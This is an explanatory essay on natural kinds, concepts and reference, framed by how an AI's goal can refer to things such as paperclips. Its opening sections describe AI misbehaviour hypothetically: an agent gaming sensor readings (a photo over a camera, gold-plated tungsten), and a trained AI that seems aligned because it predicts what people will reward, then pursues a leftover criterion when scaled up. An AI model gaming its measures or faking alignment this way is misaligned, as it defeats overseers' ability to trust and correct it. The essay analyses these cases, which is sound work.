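# Natural kinds, similarity clusters, and how an agent's goal can refer to things in the world

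## What is being asked about "paperclip", and why does it matter for an agent's goal?

A category is a group of things classed together, such as paperclips, gold or birds. Philosophers have long disputed whether some categories match divisions that exist independently of human interests, and how a word comes to apply to the members of a category and nothing else. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) similarly ask how a machine's goal could depend on a category of things in the world, and what would follow if the machine's category differed from the one its designers had in mind. They often use the paperclip as their example, because of a thought experiment about a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can.

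Someone who works in a stationery warehouse can pick the paperclips out of a mixed tray in a few seconds, but she has more trouble telling a new colleague what makes something a paperclip. "A small piece of bent metal for keeping papers together" covers staples and leaves out plastic clips. If she drops the metal and adds that the thing must come off without leaving holes, the definition includes bulldog clips. She would also hesitate over a clip straightened to press a reset button, or a half-kilo brass paperclip used as a paperweight. None of this slows her down at work, since she rarely sees such objects and can ask somebody when she does.

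Her concept of a paperclip is whatever in her mind represents paperclips and lets her sort them and reason about them. The extension of the word "paperclip" is the set of all things it applies to, including paperclips in warehouses she will never visit. Its intension is the rule, description or criterion that determines which things those are, and she cannot state it. Two terms can have the same extension but different intensions. In her warehouse, "paperclip" and "thing in bin 14" may cover the same objects today, but the rules differ, and after the next delivery the two terms could cover different objects. A phrase can also have an intension but an empty extension. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Rao Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis, gives the case of a system whose goal is to locate someone's sister when that person has no sister.

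Now suppose an engineer tells a machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and the machine can do so on a huge scale with nobody at hand to ask. If every paperclip counts equally, the machine gets the most from a tonne of steel by making the smallest and flimsiest object that still counts as a paperclip. The warehouse worker would probably have hesitated over that object. Doubtful cases are therefore no longer rare, and what the machine builds depends on how it classifies them.

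### Three separate questions

Discussions of the paperclip example often conflate three questions. The metaphysical question is whether the category matches a division that exists in the world regardless of how we classify things, in which case philosophers call it a natural kind. The semantic question is what makes the word "paperclip", or a symbol in a program, refer to these objects and not to others. The engineering question is how to build a system whose behaviour depends on paperclips.

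Gold makes it easy to see that whether a kind is a real division in nature is a separate question from what a word for it refers to. Gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons, and the case for calling that a real division is about as strong as such cases get. Goldsmiths had words for gold thousands of years before anyone knew of protons, and they could not tell every lookalike from the real thing. People who agree on all the chemistry can still disagree about what those words referred to. They may have already referred to the element, because they referred to whatever shared the nature of the samples the goldsmiths had handled. Or they may have referred to anything that fitted the goldsmiths' description of gold as heavy, yellow and slow to tarnish.

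Suppose the semantic question is also settled, and everyone concerned uses "gold" to mean the element. An engineer who wants a machine to accumulate gold still has to connect the machine's goal to gold itself. She might use a handheld X-ray analyser, which identifies the elements in a surface from the energies of the X-rays that come back. It works well on ordinary jewellery, and it can be built without settling any question about natural kinds or reference. But the X-rays come back only from a thin outer layer, so a tungsten bar with thick enough gold plating gives the same reading as a gold bar. A machine that maximised the readings could therefore plate tungsten instead of accumulating gold, even though nobody had made a mistake about what gold is or what the word means.

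"Paperclip" is probably a weaker candidate for a natural kind, because people made up the category for their own convenience. The word can still refer, as the warehouse worker and her colleagues show when they talk about paperclips successfully. But the engineer's job may be harder, because a machine that studies the world without sharing human purposes may have less reason to form the category by itself.

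### What an agent's goal consists of

An agent, in this literature, is a system that chooses actions in order to bring about some outcomes and avoid others. A utility function describes its goal by giving each possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as large as possible. For the paperclip machine the obvious choice is U(w) = the number of paperclips in outcome w. The machine cannot be sure which outcome an action will lead to, so it weighs each outcome by its probability and picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

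EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w), where the sum runs over all outcomes w.

If one plan has a 90% chance of producing 1,000 paperclips and another has a 10% chance of producing 20,000, and each produces none otherwise, their expected utilities are 900 and 2,000, so the machine chooses the second plan.

The formula treats outcomes as though the machine could inspect them and count. It cannot. What it has is a world model, the part of an agent that predicts what it will observe and what its actions will bring about. A simple world model might predict that if the robot arm tips a box over, the camera will show bits of wire on the floor. The objects, properties and states out of which the agent builds this model make up its ontology. A stock-control program, for instance, has an ontology of bins, item codes and quantities, and there is nothing in it about wire or paper. (As Pärnpuu points out, philosophers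 use "ontology" for the study of what exists, and computer scientists use it for the way a particular system represents reality. The computer scientists' sense is the one that matters for an agent's goal.)

Many quantities in an agent's world model are latent variables, which the agent does not observe directly but which explain what it does observe. One example is the number of paperclips in a sealed box. That number explains both what a scale reads when the box is on it and how the box rattles when shaken, and the agent can estimate it from either.

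An agent with a world model can have a goal about its sense data or a goal about the world. A goal about sense data might be to show as many paperclips as possible in the agent's camera feed. A photograph of a heap of paperclips, taped in front of the lens, would satisfy this goal as well as a real heap and be far easier to produce. Adding more cameras and a scale would make the trick harder, but the goal would still concern readings. A goal about the world concerns the paperclips themselves, including those that no camera will ever see. To pursue such a goal, the agent has to compute its score from the latent parts of its model, and someone or something has to have determined which parts to use.

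The machine computes a function of the state of its model, f(m), and its designers hope that f(m) rises and falls with the number of paperclips in the world. The goal takes this form because, according to Pärnpuu, a system that models its environment must have goals that use the model's categories. In the stock-control program, the only available goal is something like "raise the quantity recorded for item 14", and the connection between that number and actual paperclips depends on barcode scanners and on staff who scan honestly. Ontology identification is the problem of making a goal track the intended things in the world, however the agent represents them. The problem remains even when the target has a precise scientific definition, which is why the technical literature often uses diamond as its example instead of paperclips.

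An agent's goal is harder to identify when the agent learns by trial and error. Pärnpuu describes a neural network trained with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward, as a system for which maximising utility means getting the largest reward signal. That fairly describes how the training process grades the network. But the trained network itself may pursue the signal, the thing the signal was supposed to measure, or something else that accompanied both during training, and one version of the paperclip story depends on which it pursues.

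### The paperclip maximiser and its two versions

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human minds at practically everything, need not have human motives. Its only goal could be something "completely arbitrary", such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later uses the same example to illustrate an accident, in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system and the machine starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

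Bostrom's paper doesn't mention an order to make paperclips. Retellings usually add a company that gives this order and an AI that obeys it to the letter, at the expense of everything else. Bostrom leaves open what the programmers' mistake was, so they may have asked for paperclips or for something else. Two passages come near the theme of literal obedience. In one, he warns that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it. In the other, he suggests that designers need not always define a goal in detail, since they could have the superintelligence work out what they really intended and so reduce the risk from clumsy wording. The machine would then need a goal that refers to its designers' intentions, which are harder to refer to than paperclips.

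In the version told by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a company is training a research AI to do something useful, perhaps to obey human orders safely. There is no paperclip factory, and nobody wants paperclips. The engineers cannot read the AI's preferences, which are in neural networks that act on a representation of the world built by other neural networks. At some point the system seems to start behaving well, but this is when it models people well enough to predict what they will reward and what they do not want to hear. The company then scales it up. A criterion left over from training, which may have begun as something about a counter for the reward signal, becomes a utility function over the whole environment. The arrangement of matter that scores highest on this function, per unit of matter, might happen to be a tiny molecular structure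 shaped roughly like a paperclip.

*Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, uses the terms "outer alignment failure" and "inner alignment failure" to distinguish the two stories. In an outer failure, people give the AI the wrong goal, while in an inner failure, they give it one goal and its internal processes converge on another. According to the entry, many people took the paperclip story as a lesson about outer failure, but Yudkowsky has since stated that he originally meant inner failure. The new title replaces "paperclip" with "squiggle", which fits a target that nobody would have called a paperclip in advance.

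It is less clear how far the historical claim holds up. The edit history of LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, the same entry under its old name, shows that editors credited Bostrom's paper, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003, and then a post by Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list. An editor also replaced a plain statement of the originally intended lesson with a report of what Yudkowsky has said about it. The claim therefore rests on his later testimony. He has also described the original point more broadly: a superintelligence's utility function may reach its maximum in states that we would see as nearly worthless, even on the most generous view of what has value. That is compatible with an inner failure but does not require one, and it is close to what Bostrom wrote in 2003.

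In Yudkowsky's version, the designers never get their intended concept into the AI's goal. Better wording would not have saved them, because the words they chose did not determine what the system ended up pursuing. The concept "paperclip" plays no part in the machine's goal, and an onlooker applies the word to the result because of its shape. In the popular retelling, by contrast, the company said "paperclips", the AI's goal is about paperclips, and the disaster comes from leaving out everything else that people care about. Anyone who accepts that retelling has already assumed that the semantic and engineering questions have answers.

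The retelling also omits that a goal "about paperclips" can mean different things, even if everyone agrees on what a paperclip is. Bostrom's machine is meant to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, so it could add to its count by repeatedly melting down old clips and making new ones from the metal. The LessWrong entry refers in one place to the number of paperclips in the universe and in another to the number in the machine's collection. Melting down clips to remake them would not increase either number.

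People may also disagree about what counts as a paperclip. In February 2004 a correspondent on SL4, a mailing list about the prospects of superintelligence, wondered what would happen if a paperclip-making machine started to think about the purpose of its product. It might decide that plastic works as well as metal, or that report covers hold papers together better than any clip. It might even give up on fastening papers and turn to magnetic media. The reply, *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, was "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" The writer added that it does not matter at all to a mind that only wants paperclips. Both correspondents seem to have had ordinary office paperclips in mind, not molecular shapes. The reply is right about report covers if the machine classifies paperclips by form, but if it classifies them by function, as things for keeping papers together,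 then making report covers also achieves its goal.

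## What would make a category a natural kind?

Whether something counts as a paperclip because of its shape or its use seems to depend on who is sorting and why. Many philosophers think gold is different, mainly because people can learn so much about all gold from a few samples. A chemist who finds that a gold sample dissolves in mercury and withstands most acids can expect the same of gold from any mine. If she studies white things instead, she may find that snow melts in her hand and that paper burns, but she can't infer from either result how chalk will behave.

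The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill remarked that white things do not form a natural kind, although they share a property (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Kinds*, 2008). A natural kind should also support induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Richard Boyd's *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) describes a long tradition of philosophers who held that the properties defining a kind must indicate many others, as a matter of fact and not of logic. For example, gold, whose atoms have 79 protons, dissolves in mercury, but no one could infer this from the meaning of "79 protons" the way they can infer "unmarried" from "bachelor".

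According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, W. V. Quine in 1969 allowed any set whose members share a natural property to count as a kind, so white things were at least a candidate, and he held that positively charged objects do form one. That puts a uranium nucleus in the same kind as a jumper that someone has rubbed with a balloon. Quine was right that such a category can support induction, since observed cases confirm the law that positively charged objects repel one another. But knowing that an object is positively charged tells us only what the charge will do, not how big the object is or what it consists of. With gold, we can infer a dozen properties from two or three others. A theory of natural kinds has to explain why so many properties occur together, and whether the world or the classifier determines where the category ends.

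### Essentialism

Essentialists explain the properties of gold by its essence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines an essence as consisting of intrinsic properties, which a thing has regardless of its relations to anything else. All members of the kind, and nothing else, have these properties, which cause and explain the properties by which people usually recognise the members. The essence of gold is its atomic number, 79. The number of protons in a nucleus fixes its electric charge, which explains how the electrons are arranged around it, and that arrangement explains how the atom reacts. The chemist's first sample is a good guide to the rest because every gold atom has the same number of protons.

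Essentialism also accounts for sharp boundaries between kinds. A gold nucleus has 79 protons and a mercury nucleus has 80, with no possible number in between, so nobody has to decide where gold stops and mercury begins. Brian Ellis, a prominent essentialist, takes gaps like this as scientific evidence for kinds with essences. If one kind shaded smoothly into the next, he argues, people would have to draw the line themselves and the kinds would not be natural.

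In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived essentialism with arguments about how words refer. They rejected the view that a word like "gold" refers to whatever fits the speakers' description. Kripke argued that something that looked just like gold would not be gold if it lacked atomic number 79. He also argued that if gold's yellow colour turned out to be an optical illusion, we would conclude that gold is not yellow, rather than that gold does not exist. Fitting the description is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for being gold.

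Putnam's best-known argument is a thought experiment called Twin Earth, which goes as follows.

1. Imagine a planet that matches Earth in every respect people can readily observe, with a twin for each person.
2. The clear, tasteless liquid that people drink there does not consist of H₂O. It consists of very different molecules, to which Putnam gives the made-up formula XYZ.
3. The inhabitants call this liquid "water". If neither planet has discovered chemistry yet, a woman on Earth and her twin would describe what they call "water" in the same terms.
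4. Does the Earth woman's word apply to XYZ? Intuitively it does not, and if she travelled there and called the liquid water, she would be mistaken.
5. The two women therefore associate the same description with words that have different extensions, so the description cannot be what determines the extension. Something outside their heads must contribute. Each woman's community has had contact with one of the two liquids, and uses the word for whatever is the same liquid as those samples.

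If Putnam is right, the ancient goldsmiths' words already referred to the element, and their intension was something like "the same stuff as this".

The philosopher Nathan Salmon has shown that no theory of reference is enough to establish that gold or water has an essence. Suppose that water is whatever is the same substance as this sample, and that this sample has the structure H₂O. To conclude that other water has that structure too, we need to add that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure, and that premise is already essentialist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the conclusion's plausibility may still be evidence of strong essentialist intuitions. Even if it is, intuitions are weak evidence about the structure of matter, and most of the support for the conclusion has to come from chemistry.

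Chemistry also has cases less simple than gold. The word "jade" covers two distinct minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A carver who pointed to a tray of samples and meant "whatever shares the nature of these" might have been pointing at samples with two different natures. Essentialists can reply that jadeite and nephrite are kinds and jade is not. That seems right, but it means people can use a word successfully for centuries, with samples in front of them, even though it doesn't refer to a single kind.

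Isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons, raise the question of which part of the hidden structure is the essence. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 both have 92 protons but differ in radioactivity. The difficulty is easy to miss with gold, because practically all natural gold is a single isotope. An essentialist can treat isotopes as sub-kinds within an element. But a physicist who sorts atoms by how they decay will group tritium, a radioactive isotope of hydrogen, with carbon-14 rather than with ordinary hydrogen, so her groups cut across the elements. Some essentialists accept both classifications, each with its own essences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, knowing a thing's essence then gives only part of the important information about it.

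Even pure liquid water contains the charged fragments H₃O⁺ and OH⁻ as well as H₂O molecules. Robin Hendry, a philosopher of chemistry, responds that H₂O molecules are constituents of water roughly as eggs are constituents of a cake, in that the molecules go into the water but don't all keep their form.

Biological species are the hardest case. No gene sequence is found in every *Drosophila melanogaster* fruit fly and in nothing else. Evolution can remove a trait without producing a new species, so members need not share any particular trait. Resemblance is not enough either, since a catlike animal that evolved independently on a distant planet would not be a cat. Some essentialists therefore treat ancestry as the essence of a species. That may give every member something in common, but ancestry does not explain the members' other properties the way atomic number explains an element's. Siberian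 Huskies and Border Collies have a common ancestor, but huskies suit the cold while collies cope well with heat. Ellis instead restricts natural kinds to physics and perhaps chemistry. He then needs another explanation of why a zoologist who has studied fifty tigers can predict so much about the next one.

### Boyd's clusters

Boyd offers an explanation that does without essences. In a living body, homeostasis is the regulation that keeps quantities such as temperature within a normal range. Boyd borrows the word for kinds whose typical properties stay together because something in the world keeps them together. His account of a homeostatic property cluster comes down to these conditions:

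1. Certain properties often occur together, though not without exception.
2. One or more causal mechanisms bring this about.
3. The cluster and its mechanisms together define the kind. Researchers have to find out which properties and which mechanisms count towards membership, and how much.
4. A thing can belong to the kind while lacking some of the properties.
5. Some things may neither clearly belong nor clearly fall outside, and a sharper definition would be scientifically misleading.
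6. The category is useful for induction and explanation because it matches causes in the world.

Tigers typically have stripes, four legs and the teeth of a meat-eater, and they hunt alone. A white tiger, or one that has lost a leg, still has most of this cluster of properties. Several mechanisms keep the properties together. Tigers breed with other tigers, which spreads genes through the population, and their embryos develop along similar lines. They also face the same selection pressures, so a tiger that deer could see from far away would probably leave fewer cubs. Zoologists can therefore make good predictions about the next tiger, though with less certainty than chemists have about gold. When one species splits into two, some animals are in between for a while. Boyd, following Darwin, says that the split depends on these intermediate populations, so a definition that assigned every animal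 to one species or the other would obscure something biologists need to know.

The philosopher Ian Hacking had argued that when the members of a category share only a family resemblance, people, not nature, have grouped them. Boyd replies that in many clusters, causes hold the properties together whatever anyone decides. He does not claim this for every category. He expects the definition of "gene" to contain few conventional features, the definition of "fish fork" to be largely arbitrary, and the definition of being legally married in New York State to be a mixture of the two. On his view, a definition must fit the world to the extent that people use the category to predict and explain things.

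Many philosophers came to define a natural kind as a homeostatic property cluster, based on Boyd's account. In *NK≠HPC* (2014), P. D. Magnus argues that being such a cluster is neither necessary nor sufficient. It is not necessary because electrons are a natural kind if anything is, and no mechanism keeps an electron's mass at its value. The mass is a basic parameter of physics and is exactly the same in every electron. Being a cluster is not sufficient because causes also hold trivial clusters together. Magnus takes up another philosopher's worry that chartered accountants might qualify, since passing the same exams gave them shared properties. Even if we accept accountants as a natural kind, there are worse cases, such as the books below a leaking pipe, which have warped covers and a musty smell from the same cause.

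Magnus recommends asking separately what distinguishes natural kinds from arbitrary categories and what in the world enables a particular category to meet that standard. He answers the first question by saying that natural kinds are the categories science needs in order to succeed in some field. Homeostatic clusters answer the second question for species and many other kinds, but electrons need a different answer. He points out that Boyd never equated natural kinds with homeostatic clusters, and had called the clusters "an important family of natural kinds". Magnus also distinguishes clusters whose members share a history from those whose members do not. Any two tigers have common ancestors, whereas water could form independently on two planets and be water on both. This fits the intuition that the catlike animal on the distant planet is not a cat.

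### Stability instead of mechanisms

Matthew Slater (2014) raises a different objection in *Natural Kindness*, that mechanisms are the wrong thing to look for even in biology. He compares them to the thermostat in his guest room, which keeps the temperature steady only while the power is on. If the wiring is unreliable, the existence of the thermostat does not explain why the room stayed comfortable all night. A robot could switch the thermostat back on, but then something would have to keep the robot working. Similarly, a mechanism behind a cluster does not guarantee that the cluster is stable enough to rely on.

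Slater also discusses a regress that the philosopher Carl Craver identified. The liver cells in Slater's body and those in his wife's belong to one kind, yet different physical mechanisms maintain them. A defender of Boyd's account will say that the two mechanisms are of the same kind, but must then explain what makes them so. If the answer is another mechanism, the same question arises about that one.

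A useful cluster may have no mechanism holding it together. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* look almost identical but are reproductively isolated species. Biologists might still want to count the whole genus *Drosophila* as a kind. Interbreeding cannot keep the genus's typical properties together, and Slater thinks they persist largely because nothing has disturbed them since the flies' common ancestors. Natural selection may even be making the members of a species less alike, but too slowly to stop ecologists and doctors from making good predictions about them.

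Slater therefore drops the mechanisms and keeps the stability they were supposed to provide. He compares the properties in a cluster to a group of friends who go everywhere together, so that if you meet Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall, Sarah and Tim are probably there too. Let φ be a cluster of properties, and let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be smaller selections from it. The cluster has what he calls cliquish stability when, for anything x and for many of these selections,

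p □→ ( ([φ₁]x ⇒ [φ]x) ∧ ([φ₂]x ⇒ [φ]x) ∧ … )

Here [φ]x means that x has a good many of the properties in φ. The double arrow means "makes it probable that", and p □→ means "if p were the case, then it would be true that". The formula has to hold for every supposition p that matters to the field in question and is consistent with the laws of nature and with the connections inside the brackets. It also has to hold under several such suppositions at once.

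The definition allows a thing to change kinds. A nucleus of neptunium-239 can emit an electron and become a nucleus of plutonium. It loses the properties of neptunium and gains those of plutonium, but both clusters are as tight as before.

Slater adapts the condition about relevance from the philosopher Marc Lange. A doctor wants to know whether a heart attack would have been milder if the patient had received a drug sooner, not if humans had evolved under different pressures. A generalisation that holds through every change relevant to doctors is stable enough for medicine, even if it rests on an evolutionary accident.

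So a cluster can be a natural kind for one field and not for another. Slater accepts this but denies that people can therefore define kinds into existence. A field's aims determine how stable a cluster must be, and for how long, but whether a cluster is that stable is a fact about the world. He also admits that his account probably doesn't explain how words refer to kinds, which essentialists did try to explain. Still, it fits the contrast between gold and white things better than its rivals do. A few properties of a gold sample make many others probable, while whiteness makes almost nothing else probable, and this holds whether the explanation is an essence, a mechanism or an undisturbed history.

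### Promiscuous realism

Slater ties his kinds to fields of inquiry, usually scientific ones, while John Dupré gives everyday categories the same standing as scientific ones. His promiscuous realism holds that things resemble one another in countless respects, that people with different purposes group them by different resemblances, and that the resulting categories can cut across each other and all be real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of the lily family, in which botanists included onions and garlic. Gardeners do not call an onion a lily, and Dupré sees no reason why they should, since they are interested in how the plants look.

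Biologists disagree in a similar way. Some define a species as a group of populations that interbreed, and others as a group with common descent. Organisms that reproduce asexually can form species on the second definition but not on the first. A monist, who thinks there is one correct classification, has to say that at least one of these definitions is wrong. Dupré can say that both definitions track real relations between organisms, which seems a fair description of how biologists work.

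Dupré is still a realist, because the members of a kind must share something other than the fact that people have grouped them together. But this requirement is so weak that it is hard to see how he could exclude white things if someone had a use for that category. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of left-handed people, who share a real property that interests scissor makers but have little else in common. A promiscuous realist can answer that some kinds carry far more information than others and that scientists should prefer those. That is reasonable, but gold and white things then differ only in degree, and the amount of information a category carries replaces naturalness as the way to distinguish them.

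### Conventionalism and the success of induction

Conventionalists hold that people at least partly determine which categories count as natural. The weak form goes back to John Locke, who thought that things resemble one another in nature but that sorting them into kinds is "the workmanship of the understanding". He allowed that there might be real essences in the fine structure of matter, but doubted that anyone could find them. Strong conventionalists deny that there are any such essences, and hold that chemists and biologists construct the elements and species through their own activities.

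Boyd argues that Locke's position undermines ordinary induction. Suppose that every sample of some substance has so far cured headaches because of its fine structure. To expect the next sample to work, we need a reason to think that its structure is similar. If people drew the boundaries of the substance arbitrarily, we have no such reason, and we are not even entitled to guess. Locke saw some of this difficulty and suggested that those who know about natural bodies should define each sort by the qualities they constantly find together. But that means letting the world guide the definition, which a strict conventionalist cannot do.

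A conventionalist can answer that success in induction is relative to our interests. We count chemistry as successful because it predicts what we want to know, and a cook's categories succeed just as well in the kitchen. This explains why people care about some predictions and not others, but not why the predictions come true, since nobody's interest in acids affects what acid does to gold. Nelson Goodman gave another answer, that people have kept the categories that worked. That accounts for their good record so far, but it gives no reason to expect them to work tomorrow unless something in the world makes them work.

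Strong conventionalism also has trouble with categories that turn out to be empty, because constructing a category does not give it members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hacking's comparison of two categories with clear social origins. Paediatricians in Denver introduced "child abuse" in 1961, and investigators found real cases. In Britain in the 1990s, an exhaustive investigation of reports of "satanic ritual abuse" found no evidence for any of the charges.

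A belief sometimes changes the thing it is about, as when the belief that there will be a run on a bank causes the run. Boyd accepts such cases and replies that the belief works through ordinary causes, in this case worried customers withdrawing their money. Classifying a thing cannot by itself change its powers.

Weak conventionalists can concede most of this. They hold that the causal structure of the world and facts about the classifiers jointly determine the kinds. Slater's view is similar, though he would rather keep certain realist intuitions than defend realism as such. The remaining disagreement is about how far inquirers with different interests would agree. Laura Franklin-Hall proposes that natural kinds are the categories that would serve both us and a range of neighbouring agents with somewhat different aims and abilities. Gold looks like a good candidate, but she also imagines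 inquirers who care only about how materials behave in a centrifuge. They would classify by density, and so would group gold with tungsten, which is almost equally dense. So although a mind that needs to predict chemical reactions has a reason to form our category of gold, one with narrower interests may not.

The positions differ over borderline cases and over whether more than one classification of the same things can be correct.

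| Position | What makes a kind natural | Are borderline cases allowed? | Can more than one classification be correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essentialism | All members, and nothing else, share an essence that explains their other properties | No | Usually not, though some essentialists accept several sets of essences |
| Homeostatic property clusters (Boyd) | The category serves induction and explanation because causes keep its typical properties together | Yes | Apparently yes, for different fields |
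| Stable property clusters (Slater) | Some of the properties reliably indicate the rest, under the changes that matter to a field | Yes, as far as the field tolerates them | Yes, for different fields |
| Promiscuous realism (Dupré) | Members share some objective property that serves a purpose | Yes | Yes, a great many |
| Weak conventionalism | The world's causal structure together with the interests and abilities of the classifiers | Yes, and people decide where to draw the line | Yes, as interests differ |
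| Strong conventionalism | Only the practice of classifying | Yes, and convention settles them | None is correct apart from a practice |

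## Can a category be real without a definition?

On Boyd's and Slater's accounts, a tiger can lack stripes or a leg and still be a tiger, so zoologists don't need a list of properties that all tigers have. Many psychologists and philosophers think that furniture, games and most other everyday categories don't need such a list either. If they are right, "paperclip" may have no definition, so the warehouse worker who can't give one may still have learned the category perfectly well.

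### Family resemblance

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that the things a word covers need not all share a feature. His best-known example is the word "game". Chess and tennis have winners and losers, but nobody wins when a child throws a ball against a wall and catches it. Patience needs only one player, and chess involves no luck. Wittgenstein compared the overlapping similarities among games to the resemblances in a family, where some relatives share a nose and others a way of walking, but no trait has to appear in everyone. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, reduce the idea to a chain of items with the features AB, BC, CD and DE. Each item shares a feature with the next, but the first and last share none.

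Wittgenstein relied on his readers' sense of how they use words, but Rosch and Mervis, psychologists at Berkeley, wanted to measure the pattern. They took six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and chose 20 members of each, from obvious ones such as "chair" to doubtful ones such as "telephone". Earlier participants had rated each member's typicality, meaning how well it fitted their idea of the category. Rosch and Mervis then had 400 students list the attributes of six items each, with a minute and a half per item, so that 20 students described every item. Two judges removed plainly false attributes. If students had listed an attribute for one item but missed it for another that clearly had it, the judges added it.

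Each attribute got a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of the weights of its attributes:

score(item) = Σ n(a), where a runs over the item's attributes and n(a) is the number of category members that have a.

For instance, if 14 of the 20 vehicles had wheels, "has wheels" would add 14 to a car's score, while an attribute that only cars had would add 1.

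The scores predicted typicality closely. Their rank correlation ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean that both put the items in exactly the same order. In two of the six categories, no attribute belonged to all 20 members. The other four had one such attribute each, but it was often also true of things outside the category, as "you eat it" is true of bread as well as every fruit.

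These results also suggest why people feel sure a definition exists. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, and the five least typical shared two. For clothing, the numbers were 21 and none. Someone who hears "clothing" and thinks of trousers, shirts and skirts will notice how much they have in common, and probably won't think of wristwatches.

However, the judges could not add an attribute that no student had mentioned, so the tally would miss a defining property that was too obvious or too abstract for anyone to write down. Rosch and Mervis also found many more attributes that all the members had when they used pictures of narrower categories, such as chairs and cars. "Paperclip" is probably more like "chair" than "furniture" in this respect. But even a long list of common attributes is not a definition if other things have them too. The most typical chairs and cars again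 had the most attributes in common with other members of their category, and they also had the fewest in common with neighbouring categories, such as stools and trucks.

A correlation can't show that overlap makes a thing typical, so Rosch and Mervis also invented some categories. One consisted of the strings JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, with the letters of each string scrambled to hide the pattern from students. No letter occurs in all six strings, but the middle two overlap most with the rest. Students learned to tell such categories from others that shared no letters with them. On average they made 2.8 errors on the central strings and 5.5 on the outermost ones. Even after practice they were slower on the outermost strings (692 milliseconds against 560), and they ranked the central strings as better examples. In a control category whose strings all overlapped equally, the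 researchers found no such differences. Only ten students learned each type of category, but because the researchers had decided which strings would overlap, the result is good evidence that overlap caused the differences.

### What people might store

Rosch and Mervis described how the members of a category are related, but did not claim to know how people sort new things. According to prototype theories, people compare each new thing with a summary of the typical member. According to exemplar theories, they compare it with individual members they remember.

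Robert Nosofsky published an influential exemplar model in 1986. It treats each thing as a point in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as length or brightness. In a simple form, it has three steps:

1. Find the distance between the new thing i and each remembered thing j: d(i, j) = c × Σ wₖ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|. The sum runs over the dimensions k, wₖ is the attention the person pays to dimension k, and c is how finely she discriminates.
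2. Turn each distance into a similarity that falls off exponentially: s(i, j) = e^(−d(i, j)). Each further unit of distance divides the similarity by about 2.7.
3. Add up the similarities to the remembered members of each category. If the totals for categories A and B are S_A and S_B, the probability that she chooses A is S_A / (S_A + S_B).

Suppose that a birdwatcher tells robins from wrens by length alone, measured in centimetres, and that c and w are both 1. She remembers one robin of 13 cm, two of 15 cm and three wrens of 10 cm, and now sees a bird of 12 cm. The average robin is 14.3 cm long and the average wren 10 cm. The new bird is slightly closer to the average wren, so a prototype theory that used only these averages would predict that she calls it a wren. In the exemplar model, the bird's total similarity to the robins is e⁻¹ + e⁻³ + e⁻³, or about 0.47, and its total similarity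 to the wrens is 3 × e⁻², or about 0.41. The model predicts a 54% probability that she calls it a robin, because the 13 cm robin is such a close match.

Psychologists still disagree about which kind of theory better describes how people categorize things, and people may well categorize in both ways. Neither kind of theory requires a feature that all members of a category share.

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts correspond to convex regions of a space of qualities, which means that anything lying between two members is also a member. If two shades are both red, so is every shade between them. People can learn such a concept from a few examples, since they can fill in the gaps. If people assign each thing to the nearest prototype, measured by ordinary straight-line distance, the resulting regions are always convex.

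Exemplars do not guarantee convexity, because a person might remember members of one category on both sides of another. Jade, which comprises two minerals, would occupy two separate regions in a space of chemical compositions. Gärdenfors's test would then exclude jade, as the essentialists did, but jade might pass in a space of colours and textures.

### Thingspace

Yudkowsky presented a geometric version of the cluster view in his 2008 essay *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*. Thingspace is an imaginary space with at least one dimension for every property an object could have, so each object is a single point. A robin's point has coordinates for its mass, volume, shape, colour and even each base in its DNA. Bigger robins tend to be heavier, so if we plot mass against volume, the robins fall roughly along a line.

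All the world's birds can be placed in this space so that the distances between them match, as closely as possible, how similar they seem to people. Robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight clusters close to one another. Eagles and falcons are a little way off, and penguins and ostriches are further out. Yudkowsky thinks the birds were already distributed like this before anybody had a concept of them. People observed the cluster and formed a concept that roughly fits it.

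Definitions come last in this account, and they serve only to lead a listener to the right cluster. Someone who explains that birds are "feathered flying things" is trying to do this. Penguins don't fly, but Yudkowsky calls that objection nitpicking if the listener now knows which things the speaker means. He doubts that any simple rule would be free of exceptions, because a short phrase is much less complicated than the animals it describes. Such a definition works only if the listener already knows the cluster or can find it.

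Not every group of points deserves a word. In *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, Yudkowsky proposes drawing boundaries around regions of unusually high density. By this he means combinations of properties that occur more often than they would if the properties were independent:

P(x, y) > P(x) × P(y)

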